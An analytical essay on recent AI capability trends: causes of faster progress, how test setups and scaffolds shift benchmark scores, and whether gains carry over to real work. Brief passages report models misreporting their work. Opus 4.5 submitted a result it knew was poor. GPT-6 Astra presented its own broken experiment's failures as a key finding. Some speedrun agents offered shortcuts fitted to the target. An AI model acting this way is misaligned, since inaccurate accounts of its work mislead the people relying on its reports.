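Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for the first acceleration. It has a model attempt many tasks and reinforces the attempts that succeed. It works well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. The measures that accelerated are the ones closest to this training, and WeirdML, with its unusual limits, was not among them.

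But Epoch AI points out that in the same few months that reinforcement learning arrived, developers also began to use more computing power on each answer and to release models that write out their reasoning. A model that can think for longer and try more approaches will do better on hard tasks even with the same training. Because these changes came together, we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed. To find out, we would need an experiment that varied the training and the computing power per answer separately.

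Both causes could also produce a temporary acceleration. A developer that spends little on reinforcement learning can easily increase that spending tenfold, but not once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget. The same goes for the budget per answer, which users eventually have to pay for.

Larger inputs are the main rival explanation for the acceleration in 2026, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that these inputs account for much of it. Google DeepMind similarly credited more computing power and organisational investment for the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Todd makes a narrower argument about Anthropic. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests a model about five times larger. If Anthropic made one unusually large increase in training, it got some future progress early and can't make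 a similar increase every few months.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Computing power has grown enormously, which may explain much of the industry's progress in every period, but it can explain a change of pace only if its growth sped up. METR's finding on Anthropic should carry more weight than Imas and Garicano's view, because METR saw the figures and they presumably did not. The finding doesn't settle the question for other companies or for other inputs, such as staff and training data.

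METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI use accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, or a little under 40% of the current pace. Without it, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

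Other evidence for this cause is weaker than it sounds. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and noted that people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work.

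The amount of code written is an imperfect measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line was as good and concise as before. He presents this as a personal estimate and says others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, Anthropic's progress wouldn't necessarily double, because researchers also wait for experiments that use scarce computing power.

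OpenAI's experience suggests that heavy use of agents can produce a modest change in pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agent work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Yet OpenAI's measured pace was only about 17% above Epoch's trend. Staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still attributed most of the key ideas to people. Some of the effect may not have shown up yet, because October's work contributes to models released months later.

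The causes have different implications for 2027. Growth from catching up, or from one large increase in spending, should fade, but AI help with research could grow as the models improve. METR found no major obstacle at Anthropic that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and says it has little confidence in that conclusion.

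## How much of the gap between generations comes from the test setup?

A model's measured ability can change even when the model stays the same. When METR switched to a larger task set in January 2026, it retested 14 existing models. The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. As a result, the estimated length of the tasks Opus 4.5 could handle went from 34 times GPT-4's to 89 times.

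The gap between the two models was a factor of 34, or 5.1 doublings, before METR changed the test and a factor of 89, or 6.5 doublings, afterward. About a fifth of the newer gap, counted in doublings, therefore appeared when the test changed. The models came out two years apart, so the average doubling time between them is 4.7 months by the old numbers and 3.7 months by the new ones.

### Why the numbers moved

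Most of the change came from the tasks and from chance. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK government's AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. In Inspect, Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold suited them.

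METR considers the software a small part of the overall change, though it may have mattered more for some pairs of models. On the old tasks, switching to the new software widened the gap between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 from 31-fold to 45-fold. Some of that was probably chance, since GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks was about the same in the old and new software. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 also had a 35% shorter horizon on the new tasks, but the software can't explain that drop because METR ran those tests in the old software, shortly before the model was withdrawn.

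The old and new confidence intervals overlap. GPT-4's ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes before the change and from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes after it. Opus 4.5's narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. If the errors in the two models' horizons were independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 140 on the old tasks and from about 31 to 260 on the new ones. The two estimates of the ratio, 34 and 89, are therefore compatible, and neither is precise. But the two task sets share most of their tasks, so chance should have moved the horizons less than the intervals suggest. Some of the shift probably reflects a real difference between the task sets.

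An error of this size can't account for a two-year gap, since Opus 4.5 is far ahead of GPT-4 even at the low end. But it can easily change the comparison between models released close together. In the same re-scoring, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5, released three months earlier, shrank from 2.1 times to 1.5 times.

### One model in two scaffolds

Scaffolds can change a score much more than METR's software switch did. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of SWE-bench when a search program picked out the relevant files and the model had to write the fix in a single reply. The same model solved 12.5% in Yang and colleagues' agent scaffold, which let it open files and run code.

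That comparison was between an agent and something that was hardly an agent. CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing scientific results, provides a later example with two real agent scaffolds. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% in two steps. Replacing the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing a ninth that had become impossible added the other 17 points.

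Before the grading corrections, four Claude models had these scores:

| Model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scores nine points lower than Opus 4.1 with the CORE-Agent scaffold but 36 points higher with Claude Code. With each model's best scaffold, Opus 4.5 leads by 27 points, 78% to 51%. Comparing Opus 4.1's 51% with Opus 4.5's corrected score of 95% would be unfair, because the benchmark's makers corrected the grading by checking Opus 4.5's answers.

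The benchmark's makers don't know why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where the same researchers publish their results, shows that a third scaffold did even worse with Opus 4.5, at 33%. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists the cost of the 78% run as $87, about half that of the 42% run in CORE-Agent, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the better score.

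The same scaffold can raise or lower a model's score depending on reasoning effort. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, tested GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in a plainer one. At low effort, Luna scored 75.6% with Codex and 61.8% with the plainer scaffold. At medium effort, it scored 67.6% with Codex and 75.6% with the plainer scaffold, which also led by two points at high effort.

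Other evidence suggests that a specialised scaffold often makes little difference. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which their makers had optimised for their own models. When METR resampled the results, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

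METR's transcripts suggest some reasons. Developers mostly build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its plan to the end, realised that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if scaffolds matter mainly when they hinder the model. METR's scaffolds and the commercial ones all let the model work reasonably well, so the choice among them had little effect, but CORE-Agent seems to have hindered Opus 4.5.

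### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

The clearest case of a scaffold that held models back comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. An agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses a minimal scaffold so that every company's models face the same conditions.

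After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI looked into how the model had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past a certain length.

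OpenAI changed one setting to keep Sol's reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups, its standard scaffold and one that uses the memory features of each company's own software. The scores for the Astra models come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from a later ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz quotes:

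| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its best score in the standard setup, which it reached at maximum effort.

A misleading comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% soon spread. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one, and acknowledges that TNW had repeated the comparison. The gap shrinks from 92 points to 55 when both models use the standard setup, and probably to about 60 when both use the adapted one, judging by Sol's score on the public games. About 40% of the headline gap therefore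 came from the setup, but a large gap remains either way.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that provider-specific settings would make the comparison less fair. This is reasonable if the aim is to see whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. The adapted score is more useful to a customer who wants to know what the product can do, because OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning.

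Better memory can also nearly eliminate the score gap between generations. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in the standard setup but by only 0.1 in the adapted one, where neither had room to improve. The remaining difference was cost, which fell from about $18,800 to $4,100.

The effect also appears outside OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5%. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source scaffold, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that scaffold. Strands has an obvious interest in that result, and a scaffold built after a test is published can be tailored to the test. Still, if the figure is right, the scaffold added more than twice as many points to Opus 5's score as the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 added in the standard setup.

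### Which way the bias runs

When researchers retest old models, the comparison with new ones is uneven because companies withdraw old models, developers build new scaffolds around new models, and budgets have grown.

METR estimated new time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so METR kept their old time horizons.

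An old score usually understates the old model's ability, because nobody retests it using what researchers have since learned about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. But retesting can also lower a score. The November 2023 GPT-4 fell below its original 8.5 minutes when it was retested, which left Opus 4.5's new score of 320 minutes 89 times as high. If GPT-4 had no longer been available to retest, the comparison would have used its old score, and the gap would have been 38 times.

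The choice of scaffold can bias the comparison in either direction. Opus 4.1 loses nine points on CORE-Bench when it moves to Claude Code, so a retest in that newer scaffold would exaggerate the progress since that model. Keeping the old scaffold for consistency underrates Opus 4.5 and understates the progress.

Larger test budgets give new models an advantage when their scores are compared with older ones. In 2024, Yang and colleagues stopped their agent at $4 per task. AISI now lets agents use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack on a company network. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview ten runs each at the full budget. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had only five full-budget runs, plus ten that stopped at 10 million tokens.

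One remedy is to give every model the same token limit. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens when it estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Growing token budgets therefore can't explain the doubling. But a low limit can understate the ability of models that could have made good use of more tokens.

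Equal budgets also may not be the fairest choice, since people cost more on longer tasks too. Redwood Research argues that agents' costs have risen because they complete longer tasks, and that a leading model still costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks at its 50% horizon. By that standard, giving a more capable model a bigger budget for longer tasks is not an unfair advantage.

A model's score can also depend on how testers divide a fixed amount of computing time. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark about making AI software run faster, compared one long run with the best of several short runs using the same total computing time. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of them. Allowing only one format would have favoured one of the models on those three tasks.

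These biases more often make old models look too weak than too strong. Sol's score on the public ARC games nearly tripled within weeks of release, and Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled, though neither model had changed. In both cases, somebody investigated because the low score was hard to believe. Few people have a reason to do that for a model that has already been replaced, so there could be many similar undiscovered cases among older models.

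### Six models on one speedrun

The best way to separate the effect of the model from that of the setup is to give several generations the same task under the same conditions. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 successive improvements.

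METR (2026) started six models from step 78, when training took about 86 seconds, and asked them to make training faster. All six had the same scaffold and 32 GPUs for experiments. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the model and the experiments.

Training time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will sometimes record a faster time by luck. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The progress recorded by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

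More money would probably not have helped the older models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped making progress early, while the newer models kept finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars. With a budget of $50, all the models might have looked equally ineffective.

METR also compared the agents with people. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it achieves as much as people would for the same money. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5, $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and zero for the two older models.

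These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizons would fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8, and their order would reverse. The estimate doesn't affect whether a model made any progress.

The newer models' gains were still small. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, and described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected others as shortcuts fitted too closely to the target. Human contributors had reduced the training time by 57% since January 2025.

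Contamination is also a risk with a public task like this, and METR found some when it started agents from a much older step of the contest. METR thinks later improvements didn't contaminate the runs that started from step 78, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it trains models on the speedrun.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which uses other AI research tasks and compares models with human experts. On four of these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently got better results than people for less money. These four tasks have no expenditure horizon, because people were not better value at any budget tested.

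### From no successes to all of them

AISI's hardest test network, Zero Energy, produced a much starker difference between generations. The agent has to take control of a simulated company network that has stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

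The results show that Astra can do something Sol couldn't do under those conditions, but they don't show how far behind Sol was, since it might have failed at the first obstacle or the last. On AISI's earlier 32-step network, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A pass-or-fail score would have given Opus 4.6 zero, even though it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos.

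Success rate also doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, because both always succeeded. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more access than intended. These conditions limit what the test can show about attacks on real companies, but they matter less for comparing models that all faced them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI regards the results as a minimum, and a better scaffold or a bigger budget could improve them, including the ones where Sol failed.

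### Vending machines and Pokémon

Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, is harder to use for comparing generations because results vary so much between runs. Some runs exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. Wang and colleagues note that every model in the original study had runs that failed, for example because the agent forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule. One good run from a new model and one bad run from an old one would therefore be weak evidence of progress. A fair comparison needs many runs of each model and should report how often the business collapses as well as the average profit.

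Pokémon has been a popular informal test of Claude models. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the starting house in *Pokémon Red*, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the game's eight gym leaders. By 2026, Fable 5 had finished *FireRed*, a remake of the same game, working from screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished *FireRed*.

These runs show real progress, since no plausible change of scaffold would turn an agent that can't find the front door into one that completes the game. But they measure the size of that progress poorly, because the game and the scaffold both changed along the way. Sol's record also shows the risk of reading too much into any one game. Sol finished *FireRed* but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's much simpler puzzles, in a scaffold that kept deleting its reasoning.

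### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers should test the models on the same version of the tasks, with the same scoring. If only the scoring changes later, they can regrade saved answers, even from models that no longer exist, but if the tasks change, they have to run the old model again. Models with public weights are useful here because no company can withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

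Each model should then run in both a shared scaffold and the one that suits it best. ARC Prize's two sets of scores come close to this. If the newer model scores higher in both, as the Astra models do against Sol, its lead can't be due to the choice of scaffold. If the order reverses between scaffolds, as it does for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, results from either scaffold alone would be misleading.

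Testing at several budgets instead of one shows whether the older model had stopped improving or would have scored higher with a larger budget. The tasks should be hard enough that the new model sometimes fails and easy enough that the old one sometimes succeeds, or they should give credit for partial progress. When models have similar scores, researchers should compare their results task by task instead of checking whether their wide confidence intervals overlap.

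The NanoGPT study meets more of these conditions than most. Every model had the same starting point, scaffold and spending limit, and METR checked the gains and published results across the whole range of budgets. But the study covers one task and one scaffold, with a single long run for each model, so GPT-5's poor result may be due to chance. Ten runs for each of the six models could have cost $600,000.

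## Do the gains carry over to real work?

An agent can be much worse at real work than at benchmark tasks and still improve equally fast at both. Suppose its time horizon goes from four hours to eight on benchmark tasks and from 15 minutes to 30 on office work. The office horizon is 16 times shorter both before and after, but both horizons have doubled. People who argue that benchmarks exaggerate AI progress often claim both that agents are less capable at real work and that they improve more slowly at it. There is strong evidence for the first claim, but the second rests on very little data, some of which is evidence against it.

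### What a benchmark leaves out

Most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and Lee points out that a lot of human work isn't. One task often depends on another. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. Benchmark makers have to remove nearly all of this because an automatic check needs a standard set in advance.

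In the Django login task from SWE-bench, for example, somebody had already noticed and reported the unnecessary database query, and the project's developers had decided it was worth fixing. The agent only had to write the code. Developers also do the earlier steps, often relying on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which part of a program the team plans to replace next month.

An agent working on SWE-bench can also assume that a solution exists, since a developer has already written one. Researchers can't assume this. According to The Decoder, the two NanoGPT speedrun contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

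Witkin notes that few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. At work, an employee who deletes the wrong file may not get a second attempt. Some newer tests are stricter, including Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. One material error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's main score to zero.

Agents do very well when the goal is clear and the feedback is quick. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The game has fixed rules, and each run ends in a clear win or loss.

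These differences explain why agents would be less successful at work, but they don't by themselves imply slower growth. If missing context halved every agent's success rate, the newest agent would keep the same proportional lead over its predecessors. Growth would be slower if developers mostly taught models skills that matter less at work. That could be happening, because reinforcement learning favours tasks that can be checked automatically. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to other work.

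### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including product design, game development and data analysis. An agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the index in October 2025, a panel of 40 judges assessed the results. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. The judges found 45.6% of the failed work below professional standard and 35.7% incomplete or malformed.

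By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the set hasn't changed, Fable 5.2 succeeded on about 99 of the 240 projects.

This is the best evidence that fast growth extends beyond tasks with automatic checks. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, or about tenfold without Fable 5.2. If success fell with project length as it does for an agent with a slope of 0.6 on METR's tasks, a 27-fold rise would correspond to about 5.5 doublings of the time horizon, compared with about 3.5 over the same period at METR's latest doubling time. The comparison is rough because the 2025 score is based on a handful of successes and the agents probably had different scaffolds and budgets. Still, it shows no sign of slower growth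 in paid work.

Freelance projects are the easiest kind of work to hand over, though, because the client has already decided what to order and written a brief. An agent that succeeds on 41% of them couldn't necessarily do 41% of an employee's job.

How well a model does at "real work" also depends heavily on which work the researchers choose. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other professionals compared the model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert about 39% of the time. A month later, it succeeded on only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index.

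Both tests used realistic work and human judges. But GDPval gave the model full instructions and all the files it needed, and most of the outputs were ordinary office documents. The freelance projects included work that is much harder to produce, such as games and product designs.

GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% less text. The gain is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how close either model comes to a professional's standard.

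*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPval chose the wrong fields because it selected them by their share of the economy, while AI's effects are concentrated in a few places. The paper's benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of frontier models. GDPval's broader selection is better for measuring whether progress reaches ordinary jobs, since a test that leaves out the fields where AI matters least can't show how far the gains have spread.

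### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both the success rates and the human times are OpenAI's estimates.

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

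| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for software development, where agents have done best on benchmarks. But many SWE-bench tasks need only small repairs to public code, while OpenAI's serving code is private and has to work with the company's other systems.

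TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Staff reported that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

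Agents can be very useful without finishing most tasks alone. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. An agent that fails three times in four on unaided work can still save hours for someone who checks its drafts. The success rates understate how much agents help, but they are the right measure of whether agents can work alone.

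*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the October tasks may not resemble the March ones.

### Work that an employer would send back

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, may reject code that passes every test. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed fixes by recent AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the fixes, according to METR's *Notes*.

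If maintainers reject about half of the fixes that a benchmark counts as successful, an agent that scores 80% would produce an acceptable fix only about 40% of the time. An older agent that scores 40% would drop to 20% at the same rejection rate, so the newer agent would still succeed twice as often. The relative gain would be smaller only if maintainers rejected a larger share of the newer agent's fixes.

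The halving also slightly understates what the agents can do. Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct code, so maintainers might have accepted some fixes that failed. Human developers rarely get everything right at the first attempt either, but they can revise their code after a reviewer comments, which the agents had no chance to do. METR doesn't claim that half of the agents' work is useless, only that taking the scores at face value may exaggerate how useful agents are without human feedback or better elicitation.

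Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 of these tasks. Epoch graded the results against lists of requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that it could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

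Even with a score of 65%, every result would have needed revision or been unusable. The unmet requirements may also be the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, it limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

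An automatic check could easily miss that mistake, because the experiment ran and produced a report. A reader who trusted the report would believe something false about the models, which is worse than having no report.

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks where they had to infer a standard from examples.

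Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability.

Employers also need consistent results. AA-AnalystAgent tests models with questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once. An analyst who asked a question only once wouldn't know whether it was one of these, so they would have to check the answer.

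Workers now often have to check other people's AI output. Jones cites a 2025 survey of 1,150 US workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In the previous month, 40% had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. The survey doesn't cover the models of 2026, but it shows how an agent can save one employee time while creating extra work for another.

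### When nobody can check the answer quickly

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers graded the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

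METR (2026) also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. The task is unusual for a benchmark because a program can't work out the answers. People have to rate the arguments first, and a model does well if it rates them the way capable people would.

Models still do poorly on these tasks, but they have improved. A year earlier, METR had graded models' test designs "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Opus 5.5 now get "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can get that grade even if METR's staff wouldn't use it. The grades also can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because nobody knows how much improvement separates one grade from the next. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

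The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the models' poor results. Benchmark tasks can require judgement, as real jobs do. Agents on *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, had to decide when to ask the user a question. But testing judgement costs much more than running a program's tests, because experts have to read every answer.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

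In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam makes the most specific case that benchmarks mislead. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates put OpenAI's horizon at almost nine hours, 33 times as long as its real horizon, and Google's at just over six hours, 41 times as long as its real horizon. He calculates that the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, were more than 100 times as long as the real ones.

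The nine-hour and six-hour figures, however, are extrapolated from the rule that every five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, which was derived from older models. Naam reads METR's chart as showing a measured 80% horizon of about four hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine minutes. The conversion may therefore overstate the gap, but most of the gap would remain without it, and the models in use at OpenAI by October would probably have had a longer horizon on METR's tasks than the early Mythos.

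A larger part of the gap comes from whose time the researchers count. METR bases its human times on newcomers to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to their own researchers, a task that METR would list at two and a half hours could appear in the companies' data as 15 minutes.

Naam accepts that this difference could be as much as tenfold, but points out that his gaps are larger. Dividing them by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1. At METR's latest doubling time, agents would close these remaining gaps in six or seven months if their horizons grew as fast at work as on benchmarks. Dividing by METR's highest ratio, 18, instead leaves factors of about two.

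Which tasks researchers delegate could account for some of the rest, but the direction of the effect is unclear. Researchers may avoid giving agents work they expect them to fail at, in which case agents would do even worse on a random sample of the company's tasks. Or they may give agents the tedious, badly specified jobs they don't want to do themselves. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such jobs. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. For an agent with a slope of 0.6, that would cut the 80% horizon by more than half.

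Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. He is right that agents' time horizons are shorter on real work. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and a manager who reads "nine hours" and assigns an agent a day of unsupervised work will be disappointed. But most of the 33-fold gap may come from measuring one side in newcomers' hours and the other in experts', and that part doesn't show that agents are less capable outside the benchmark.

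### Is the gap getting wider?

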